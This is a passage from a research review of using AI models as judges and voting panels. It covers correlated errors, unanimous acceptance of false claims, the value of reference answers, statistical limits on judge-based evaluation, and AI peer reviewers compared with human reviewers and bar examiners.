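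The formula was also inaccurate on MMLU-Pro, where its predicted floor of 41.1% was too high. A version that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted 15.5%. Allowing for additional wrong answers can't lower the prediction by itself, so the improvement must come from a lower estimate of how often models choose the most popular wrong answer.

Ding's results also suggest that agreement predicts correctness better when a question has more possible answers. In all six of the main study's comparisons, a model's agreement with itself correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on four-option GPQA questions (0.20 to 0.38). The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of possible answers may not be the only cause. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them,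 about twice as many as expected by chance.

### Why panels of judges gained less

The errors of Liu's models were at least as correlated as those of the nine judges who were worth about two independent votes. Across model families, the average error correlation was 0.47 in Liu's study, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 on the three inference datasets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. By the formula for effective votes, Liu's four models would count as 1.7. That formula depends only on whether models are wrong on the same problems, not on whether they give the same wrong answer. The judges had two or three labels to choose from, so those who were wrong on the same problem usually chose the same wrong label.

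The study of nine judges also compared its panel with the best judge on it, while Liu mainly compared a panel with methods that used only Qwen. Some of the panel's advantage over repeated samples from Qwen may therefore come from including stronger models. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the models' abilities are very unequal. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel of four raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70% to 77%.

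Other studies have also found that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. Chen tested all 455 ways to choose three models from a pool of 15, and on MMLU-Pro the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to recognise which patterns of agreement among three small models indicated a correct answer. The program beat the best of the three models by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1, so the vote was 3.5 points behind the best model. But the program needed about 3,200 questions with known answers for training and tuning.

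Liu compared votes among different models with votes among repeated samples from each of the same models, averaged over all four, to separate the benefit of variety from that of stronger models. Variety added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. In a similar comparison on MMLU-Pro, Chen used models of about equal accuracy and found that three different models beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average. Variety seems to help when the models are about equally good, but usually by less than Liu's headline result suggests.

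Neither study shows whether solving a problem is better than judging answers to it. In Liu's main comparisons, the model that wrote the candidates also scored them, so the panel and the judge differed in both model and task. Four models trained to grade solutions also scored the same candidates on four of Liu's tests. None beat the panel, but they too were different models from the panel's. A direct test would compare the candidate that DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi chose by solving the problem with the one they would choose by scoring the same 12 candidates.

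There is reason to expect solving to work better, because a wrong solution can't influence a model that hasn't seen it. GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong mathematics answers when it had first solved the problem separately. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a similar method, in which a judge writes its own answer and uses it as the reference. The judge's accuracy depended mainly on whether it could answer the question itself, and when it was confident in a wrong answer, it penalised correct responses. Agreement among several solvers protects against such errors only if the solvers don't make the same mistake.

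### When answers can't be matched

Agreement on answers can also be used to score whole models. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models that can read images reported which way symbols on eye-test charts pointed. Across eight combinations of model and setting, agreement with the most common answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. One setting agreed with the most common answer 67.7% of the time and was right 64.1% of the time. Each model's answers helped determine the most common answer, which inflates the correlation slightly. On one chart, every symbol pointed right and the models already tended to answer "right", so agreement there was poor evidence that they could read it.

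A program can easily tell whether two models both answered "right", but not whether two essays agree. Wang and colleagues write that self-consistency works only with a fixed set of possible answers, but could in principle extend to open text with a good measure of whether two responses agree. Liu measured agreement between programs by checking whether they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, they passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% otherwise.

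Essays and advice have no final answers to match. One substitute is to measure how similar the responses are in meaning, as Jiang and colleagues did, and choose the one closest to the others. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) found that this method performed nearly as well as majority voting on mathematics problems when it compared only the final answers, although voting already works for such problems.

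Longer texts can get a high similarity score even when their content differs. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 80% similarity. An evaluator who treated 80% similarity as agreement would wrongly count those high-scoring pairs as matches.

Even a perfect measure of similarity between responses wouldn't make agreement a reliable sign of good advice. Agreement works in mathematics because there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, but good advice can take many forms, and weak advice can be very common. Suppose someone asks how to get a neighbour to repair a shared fence. Eleven responses recommend a friendly conversation, and the twelfth points out that, given the details in the question, the person asking is responsible for the repair. Choosing the response most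 like the others would reject the only one that fits the situation. Models could still independently solve a calculation or check a date in an essay, but their agreement wouldn't show whether the essay was well argued or the advice was wise.

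## Unanimous errors on factual claims and the value of a reference

A panel of judges can unanimously accept a wrong date, even though a date is either right or wrong. Without a source, the judges can rely only on their training, and they may all have learned the same mistake or not know the answer. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often three judges all accepted the same false claim, and what changed when the same judges could read a source.

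### How often three judges accept the same false claim

Zhou and Lin started from FEVER, a collection of short factual claims with supporting evidence, and made false versions by changing one detail. In the Number set, they altered a year, count or quantity. For example, they changed the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* from 12 July 2013 to 14 July. In the Entity set, they replaced a name with a plausible alternative. One false claim named Elton John instead of Bruce Springsteen as a music charity's person of the year. Each set had 300 true and 300 false claims.

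The judges were three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each read the claim alone and answered "true" or "false". All three answered "true" for both of the false claims above.

Some false consensus would occur by chance even if the judges erred independently. If each accepted 40% of false claims, all three would accept the same one 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. Zhou and Lin divide the observed rate by this expected rate and call the result the lift:

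$$\text{lift} = \frac{q}{p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3}$$

Here $q$ is the share of false claims that all three judges accept, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares that each accepts. On the Number set, the judges unanimously accepted 58 of the 300 false claims, where independent errors would have produced about 22, so the lift was 2.7. On the Entity set they accepted 9, where fewer than one would be expected, and the lift was 13. The Number set had six times as many unanimous errors despite its lower lift, because each judge was much worse at spotting false numbers. An evaluator therefore needs to know the rate of false consensus as well as the lift.

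Part of the excess probably reflects difficulty, since few models will remember a release date to the day. To remove the most obscure claims, Zhou and Lin repeated the count using only false claims that GPT-4o had correctly rejected, and the lift was slightly higher on both sets. But the cause matters little to someone deciding whether to trust the panel, because the judges can accept a false claim just as easily when it is hard for all of them as when they all learned it from the same text.

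On the Number set, claims that all three judges accepted were no more likely to be true than claims that a majority accepted. The majority accepted 58.1% of true claims and 42.7% of false ones, so with equal numbers of each, 58% of accepted claims were true. All three judges accepted 27.3% of true claims and 20.1% of false ones, which also gives 58%. On the Entity set, unanimity raised the figure from 84% to 92%.

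### Sending acceptances to a source

JuryProbe uses these measurements to decide when a panel's acceptances need checking:

1. The evaluator runs the panel on a sample of claims already known to be true or false. The panel counts as high-risk if the judges' errors on false claims have an average correlation above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and a statistical test shows that so much false consensus would rarely arise by chance.
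2. If the panel isn't high-risk, its majority verdict stands.
3. If it is, every claim that the majority accepts goes back to the same three judges with a trusted reference, and their new majority decides. Rejections stand.

Zhou and Lin split each set in half at random ten times, using one half to measure the risk and the other to test the rule. The rule classed the panel as high-risk in all ten splits of each set. The table gives averages for the test halves, which had 300 claims each.

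| Set and method | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, majority without a reference | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Number, check only disputed claims | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Number, JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Number, check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |
| Entity, majority without a reference | 11.9% | 63.9% | 0 |
| Entity, check only disputed claims | 3.5% | 84.1% | 306 |
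| Entity, JuryProbe | 0% | 63.9% | 341 |
| Entity, check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only the claims on which judges disagree saves effort but lets through every false claim that they accept unanimously. JuryProbe catches those but can't recover true claims that the panel has rejected. The published figures imply that checking every claim accepted by at least one judge would do both. It would accept no false claims and 76% of true ones on the Number set, using about 630 calls, and 84% of true ones on the Entity set, using about 500.

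The risk measurement contributes less than these results suggest. When JuryProbe finds that a panel is high-risk, it checks every acceptance, which an evaluator could do without measuring risk. It saves references only when it clears the panel. It cleared the panel in all ten splits of a control set whose false claims contained an obvious internal contradiction. This saved about 85 references per 300 claims and raised the share of false claims accepted from 0.9% to 1.3%. Zhou and Lin did not find a natural set of claims on which JuryProbe reliably cleared the panel.

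The judge calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, so nearly all the expense is in finding references. Suppose that accepting a true claim is worth $1, accepting a false one costs $5, and half the claims are false. By Zhou and Lin's formulas, JuryProbe is the best of three options on the Number set if a reference costs between 42 cents and about $2.12. Checking every claim is better if references are cheaper, and relying on the panel alone is better if they are more expensive. On the Entity set, the range is 29 to 79 cents. These figures leave out the cost of the labelled sample, which an evaluator has to renew when the judges or the kinds of claim change.

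The perfect scores with a reference are also a best case, because each false claim differed from its reference by a single detail. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, was a harder test because the judges had to compare each claim with the abstract of a published paper, which nobody had edited to match. Without a reference, the small panel's majority accepted 40 of 190 false claims, 10 of them unanimously. Checking the accepted claims against the abstracts reduced the 40 to 3. A panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, accepted 44 false claims without a reference, 21 of them unanimously, so the stronger judges produced more false consensus than the weaker ones. Checking reduced the larger models' total to 2, but also lowered the number of true claims they accepted from 139 to 121.

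### Agreement with and without a key

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) found that judges agreed far more closely when they had an answer key. The team planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had twelve AI systems review the papers. A panel of three models compared each review with the list of planted errors and decided which errors the review had caught. The correlations between pairs of judges were 0.90 to 0.93. A second panel judged whether general criticisms of the unaltered papers were valid, and its correlations were 0.32 to 0.58.

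With a list, a judge only has to check whether the review mentions, say, a reversed sign in a particular equation. Without one, it has to decide whether a criticism is right and whether a small flaw is serious enough to count. This difference is why the list raises agreement, and Zubeldia and colleagues explain the gap the same way.

But the two tasks differ in more than the key. Deciding whether a criticism is valid would be harder in any case, and the panels had only two of their three models in common. The panel also judged only about 3% of the general criticisms false for the stronger systems. Like kappa, a correlation can be low when one verdict is rare, even if the judges agree on almost every case. The audit therefore can't show how much of the gap the key caused. Measuring that would require judges to grade the same responses with and without a reference.

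### Human-written, model-written and wrong references

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with definite answers, spending about an hour on each question and its reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges.

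Judges were much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference and chose between a correct and an incorrect response, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

The next table compares the judges' kappas with the experts for each source of the reference answer. It covers only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, so that its answers could serve as correct references for the other judges too.

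| Reference shown to the judge | All these questions | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A human-written reference raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.57 on questions the judge had answered wrongly. The questions were the same with and without the reference, so their difficulty can't explain the increase. Verified answers from GPT-4o did nearly as well as human-written ones, which suggests that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. Judges did worse overall with a wrong reference than with none.

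Unverified references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 standard reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. A reference can also help a judge more than extra capability can. Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with a human-written reference than the much larger GPT-4o could without one.

### Why a few correct labels can't be stretched far

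Writing a reference for every question is expensive, so an evaluator might instead label a small sample of responses and use it to correct the judge's errors on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) proves that this saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

Such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator scores models on two-option questions, using the judge's answers as the key, and the judge is right on 80% of the questions. One model is right on those and on half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 90%. It also scores 90%, because it agrees with the judge on the 80% they both get right and the 10% they both get wrong. A perfect model scores 80%, because it agrees with the judge only when the judge is right.

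A labelled sample can correct this bias, but only up to a point. The argument has four steps:

1. The evaluator measures the bias. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a new model's 10,000 answers. People label 100 other answers and find 74 correct, while the judge accepts 82 of those 100. The judge seems to be 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 72%.
2. The 8-point correction rests on only 100 labels, and more verdicts from the judge can't make it more precise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting, the judge is only as useful as multiplying the number of labels by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with a random sample of labels and yes-or-no verdicts.
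3. Suppose the model answers a share $w$ of the questions wrongly, and the judge's verdicts are wrong equally often. The correlation is highest if the judge rejects every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes by rejecting correct ones. It then rejects a share $2w$ of the answers, and only half of those are really wrong. This gives

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2w}{2(1-w)}$$

which is always below one half. If the judge makes more mistakes than the model, the best possible value is lower still.

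4. If $\rho^2$ is at most one half, $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is at most 2. The judge can therefore do no more than double the value of the labels.

If the model and the judge are each wrong 10% of the time, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.44, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as at most 180 labels alone. But a judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, and its verdicts would add nothing to the labels. High agreement with the correct labels therefore doesn't show that a judge is useful for this purpose, nor does it guarantee a correct ranking. At 90% agreement, an uncorrected judge could score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, which would reverse any true gap of less than 20 points.

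In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain was usually well below a factor of two. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain slightly. Dorner and colleagues' argument also applies to a panel of judges whose combined verdict is no more accurate than the model under test.

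The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A reference can make judging much easier, and then the limit no longer applies. Someone still has to write or verify the reference, but the same reference can be used to judge every model that answers the question. More information about the judge could also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance to estimate a model's score, and lets those rates differ between kinds of output.

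### Passing uncertain cases to people

An evaluator can also use a small set of labels to decide which verdicts to trust. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), presented at ICLR 2025, describes a system in which a judge compares two responses and gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the evaluator can pass the case to people.

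Models' stated confidence was far too high, so Jung and colleagues estimated confidence differently. They showed the judge a few preferences from one human annotator and asked for its verdict on a new pair, then repeated this with examples from other annotators, usually five in all. They took the average probability of the favoured verdict as the confidence, which falls when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4 Turbo on one set of comparisons, this method cut the average gap between confidence and agreement with people from 0.215 to 0.095.

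To set the threshold, the evaluator starts with a very high value and lowers it step by step. At each step, the evaluator uses the human-labelled cases above the threshold to calculate an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people. Suppose the target is 90% agreement and 100 cases are above the threshold. If the judge disagrees on 5 of them, the limit is about 9.1%, so the threshold can go lower. With 6 disagreements, the limit is about 10.3%, so the evaluator keeps the previous threshold. The judge's verdicts on new cases of the same kind will then meet the target with a probability of at least 90%, the level that Jung and colleagues chose for their experiments.

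They tested this on summaries of online posts, with 500 labelled cases and three judges, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system met the 90% target in 90.8% of runs and gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every case alone, it never met the target. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the system gave verdicts on 79.1% of cases with over 80% agreement, and the two cheaper judges decided most of them.

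Zhou and Lin object that methods based on disagreement can't catch errors on which all the judges agree. That is true of any single case, but Jung and colleagues' labelled cases would reveal such errors if they were common. If a panel is wrong on 42% of its unanimous acceptances, as on the Number claims, even the most confident verdicts may fail a 90% target, and most cases would go to people. The guarantee can't separate the majority opinion of human annotators from the truth. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may not be a reliable standard, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases.

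Dorner and colleagues point out that dropping the undecided cases can bias a comparison of models. If a judge is confident mainly on easy questions, a model that does especially well on hard ones loses credit for it. Having people decide those cases avoids the problem, but in the summary experiment they would have had to judge 44% of all cases.

### When a reference misleads

A correct reference can still lead judges to miss an error. For the control set, Zhou and Lin added a contradiction to true claims, such as a sequence of years in an impossible order. The panel accepted 4 of the 300 altered claims without a reference and 42 with one. Each reference supported the original part of the claim but didn't mention the addition, so the judges apparently confirmed what they could compare and overlooked the rest. JuryProbe avoids most of this harm because it never uses a reference to overturn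 a rejection.

Finding the right reference is another difficulty. On the scientific claims, Zhou and Lin also tried a simple keyword search that returned one sentence from the collection of abstracts. It found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims. Checking against these sentences still cut the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to 1.6%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 59.5% to 29.5%. The judges probably rejected many true claims because the retrieved sentence was about something else.

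References can also leak into models' training data. A model that has seen the answers can repeat them, so its responses can match the key even if it couldn't have solved the problems. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists this as a weakness of fixed test sets and suggests generating new tasks. Bavaresco (2025) says that when the judges themselves are tested, leaked data make it hard to generalise beyond the dataset under study. Zubeldia and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing papers that appeared after the training cutoffs of all their models.

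Finally, comparing answers with a reference can penalise good answers that differ from it. This is most obvious when a program does the comparison by matching text. *BERT-as-a-Judge*, which covers 36 models and 15 tasks, found that such matching correlates poorly with human judgment and can confuse problem-solving ability with the ability to follow a format. A model judge can recognise the same answer in different words, but that doesn't help when a different answer is equally good. For example, one MT-Bench prompt asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and a judge that used one such post as the reference would mark down good posts about other beaches.

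Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions with definite answers, so their results don't show that references help with open-ended ones. Even on their questions, the three experts who marked each response did not settle on "correct" or "incorrect" for 14% of the responses.

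## AI panels compared with human reviewers and examiners

Experts judge some work without an answer key, as when a conference accepts or rejects a paper or an examiner marks an essay. An evaluator can compare the judgments of a panel of models with these decisions, although the experts may disagree among themselves.

### Eight models and 1,404 conference papers

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the models' judgments with the recorded human judgments at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' reply, the discussion among reviewers, and the decision by the area chair, who weighs the reviews.

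A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored the papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

Adding more models of the same kind would help little. By the variance formula behind effective votes, if one model errs as much as one person and eight models score as well as $n$ people, the number of people who would match an unlimited panel is

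$$N = \frac{7}{8/n - 1}$$

This gives 3.0 people if $n$ is 2.4 and 4.2 people if $n$ is 3.0.

Even so, a panel equivalent to two or three people could be useful. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that papers submitted to ICLR 2027 had received an average of 3.09 reviews each by early November 2026. If each review took three hours, the first round took about 188 working years.

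The models were less thorough as critics. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The researchers used a program to identify the missed weaknesses and checked the program against human annotations. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that the main measure gives no credit for problems that only the models noticed. Some of the misses may also be minor points that a second human reviewer would have left out.

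Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, pointing out the missed weaknesses, and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent again while also improving the panel's scores.

### Reading one another's reviews

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Suppose three judges give a paper 4, 6 and 8, and human reviewers give it 4. If each judge moves halfway towards the panel's average, the scores become 5, 6 and 7. The judges now agree more, but their average is still 6, two points above the human score.

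Discussion can have a similar effect on people. Among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings rose from 0.15 before the authors' reply and discussion to 0.33 after. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such changes without adding new information about the papers. Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common, so the simulation can't show how often a real reply corrects a reviewer's mistake.

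A better test of whether discussion corrects errors is whether it brings separate groups closer together. In 2021 NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, sent 882 papers to two independent committees. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. This small increase suggests that discussion did not mainly correct errors.

Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs, once with reviews written by models and once with the original human reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given the model-written reviews and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. In one case, the model-written reviews led all nine to accept a paper that the conference had rejected, while the human reviews led a majority to reject it.

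This suggests that errors in the reviews can carry over into the decision even when nine models agree on it. But the comparison favours the human reviews, because the real area chairs had based their decisions on them. Reviews by a second group of people would be a fairer comparison, and the models might have departed from the original decisions with those reviews too.

### Low agreement between AI reviewers

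AI reviewers don't always agree closely, even before any discussion. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), six models rated 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. The models also differed greatly in leniency. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rated only 7% that highly.

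These correlations are low for judges that are supposed to measure the same thing, but most are probably no lower than the correlations between human reviewers. The correlation between human ratings at ICLR 2025 started at 0.15, although the papers and the type of correlation were different. Ratings that bunch together also lower a correlation, because they leave many papers tied.

Low correlations don't show that the models' mistakes are independent, since two noisy judges can still share a bias. Leysen and colleagues found a shared bias by changing only the section in which authors describe their use of AI. All six models rated the same papers lower when the section said that AI had done all the work, so a panel of these models would agree on the penalty. The average drop on a ten-point scale ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review first.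 *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper based partly on reviews from ICLR 2026, reports excessive agreement among AI reviewers, on single papers and across papers.

### When examiners disagree and the models don't

If experts interpret a marking rule differently, a panel of models may follow only one of their interpretations. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a mock Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essay answers. All had the question, the official marking rules and a reference answer.

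Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the legal exception that decided the case. The rules don't specify how serious such an omission is. The table shows the marks from the examiners and from the three models that the researchers studied most closely.

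| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models mentioned the missing exception but treated it as less serious than examiner A did. Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners. On the ten answers to the other two questions, it was 0.75 for both groups.

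A pass requires about half marks. Examiner A would have failed all three answers, while the other examiners and the three models would have passed them. An evaluator who saw only the models' marks and their alpha of 0.77 would think the answers were clear passes and would not know that the result depended on which examiner marked them.

Choosing judges by their agreement with experts can make this worse. The examiners' average mark for the first answer was 5.3. A judge that agreed with A would be 4.3 points from that average, and one that agreed with B only 1.7. An evaluator who chose judges this way would tend to drop any that shared the minority view.

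Weighting judges by their agreement with the panel could reduce the influence of expert examiners. When the researchers ranked all 29 markers by their average correlation with the others, the three examiners came 22nd, 24th and 27th.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 models as agreeing with examiners B and C. These models averaged at least 5 on the three disputed answers, but only 16 of them were within the 6 to 8 range that B and C used. Three other models fell between A and the other two examiners. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A with an average of 2.3, but gave one of the answers 5.5.

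The study can't show how common A's view is among examiners, because only one of the three held it. If a third of all examiners agreed with A, 26 models that each took the view of a randomly chosen examiner would all miss A's view only about once in 38,000 tries. If one examiner in twenty agreed with A, they would all miss it 26% of the time. So the models may have overlooked a common legal view or an unusually strict one.

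Eight of the models had also sat the exam, so their scores allow a small test of PiCO's idea that good writers are good judges. The researchers conclude that exam results don't predict how well a model judges, because Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam score but leaned most clearly towards B and C. But that lean shows which side a model took, not how well it marked. When each model's correlations with the three examiners are averaged instead, models with better exam scores tend to be closer to the examiners. The correlation is about 0.68, although eight models are too few for a firm conclusion.

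### Why agreement can't identify the right consensus

The Thai examiners' marks revealed a disagreement that wasn't visible in the models' marks. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that if all the judges rely on the same limited view of the items, their outputs alone can't show whether their consensus is right.

Their Theorem 1 calls this view a shared representation, $Z$. It consists of the features through which the judges perceive a paper's quality. Papers with the same representation look alike to every judge, even if an expert would accept one and reject the other. For a group of papers that look alike, let $g$ be the share that the panel recommends and $\eta$ the share that an expert would accept. The argument then has four steps:

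1. Within the group, the panel can't tell good papers from bad ones, so its verdicts are independent of the expert's. The panel is right with probability $g\eta + (1-g)(1-\eta)$.
2. The judges' outputs depend on how the papers look to them, and $\eta$ has no effect on those outputs. Two sets of papers with different values of $\eta$ can therefore produce exactly the same pattern of votes.
3. If $\eta$ is 1, the panel is right on a share $g$ of the group, and if $\eta$ is 0, it is right on a share $1-g$. Averaging over all groups gives the full range of accuracies that fit the same votes. If the panel always gives papers that look alike the same verdict, the range runs from 0% to 100%.
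4. The best a panel can do is give every paper in a group the verdict that is more often right for that group. It will still be wrong on the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, however many judges it has.

For example, suppose that 400 of 1,000 papers look strong to the judges and the other 600 look weak. Each judge independently recommends 90% of the strong-looking papers and 10% of the weak-looking ones. A majority of three judges then recommends 97.2% of the strong-looking papers and 2.8% of the weak-looking ones. The next table shows how accurate the panel would be under four assumptions about the experts.

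| Papers that experts would accept | Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of three judges | Accuracy of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strong-looking, no weak-looking | 82% | 97.2% | 100% |
| 70% of strong-looking, 20% of weak-looking | 82% | 74.5% | 76% |
| Half of each | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| No strong-looking, all weak-looking | 82% | 2.8% | 0% |

Cohen's kappa between two judges is 0.63 in every row, and no other statistic of their votes would distinguish the rows. Dawid and Skene's method and CARE also need an assumption about which hidden factor is quality.

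The last row is implausible for real papers, since single models agree with human reviewers about as well as other people do. But that evidence compares models with people, not with other models. The theorem also assumes that new judges have access only to information the existing judges could already see. A judge that runs a paper's code might improve the panel by finding an error that no reader could find from the text alone.

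### What a random audit adds

If experts check only the papers that a panel recommends, they learn how many of those are good but not how many good papers the panel rejected. This happened at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI agents. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that three models scored 253 submissions and passed 79 to human experts, who accepted 48. The experts would have agreed with 61% of the panel's recommendations. But the panel could have found anywhere from 22% of the acceptable papers (48 of 222), if all 174 rejected papers were acceptable, to 100%, if none were.

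Chang and Zhang show how to narrow such a range by recording which reviewers nominated each accepted paper. In their example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 submissions to experts, who accept 120. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If the first two reviewers find good papers independently, all three missed about 30 × 30/6, or 150, good papers. If the first two tend to find the same papers, the panel missed at least that many. It would then have found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%.

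That limit holds only if the reviewers don't have complementary specialities. An audit avoids this assumption by having experts review a random sample of the rejected papers, which the evaluator uses to estimate how many of all the rejected papers are good. Reviewing 192 of the 800 rejected papers is enough to estimate that number to within 50 with 95% confidence.

If the experts found that 48 papers in the sample, or a quarter of it, were good, the panel would have missed an estimated 200 good papers in all. It would have found about 38% of the good papers, with a margin of error from about 32% to 44%.

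The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of judges, because the experts test the panel's final verdict. But 192 expert reviews cost almost as much as the experts' original work. The audit also needs a standard that experts share. If only one examiner had checked the disputed Thai answers, the result would have depended on the choice of examiner, so at least two experts should review each paper in the sample.

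### Human decisions are noisy too

When an AI panel disagrees with human reviewers, the reviewers may be wrong. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one rejected about half of those the other accepted. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on about a quarter of all decisions. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, only 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again when the selection was repeated with new reviewers.

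Noise in the human ratings can make models' errors look correlated, just as mistakes in an answer key can. If this noise has the same variance as each model's independent error, the measured errors of two models will correlate at 0.5 even though the models share no mistakes.

Wei and colleagues' comparison with people partly answers this objection. If they measured people's errors against the same kind of ratings, noise in the ratings affected those errors too, so it can't explain why the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. But human reviewers may also share tastes, and a study that uses their judgments as the standard can't detect this.

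Models may write better reviews than people. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects that ChatGPT judged some of the comparisons and might share the preferences of the model that wrote the reviews. Former editors also compared the reviews, but Li argues that they hadn't read the papers closely enough to assess scientific depth. Even if models do write better reviews, a panel of them could still make correlated errors in its scores.

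A conference can use AI reviews without relying on AI scores. For its 2026 edition, the AI conference AAAI added one unscored AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Of 5,834 survey responses, 53.9% called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% said they were not.

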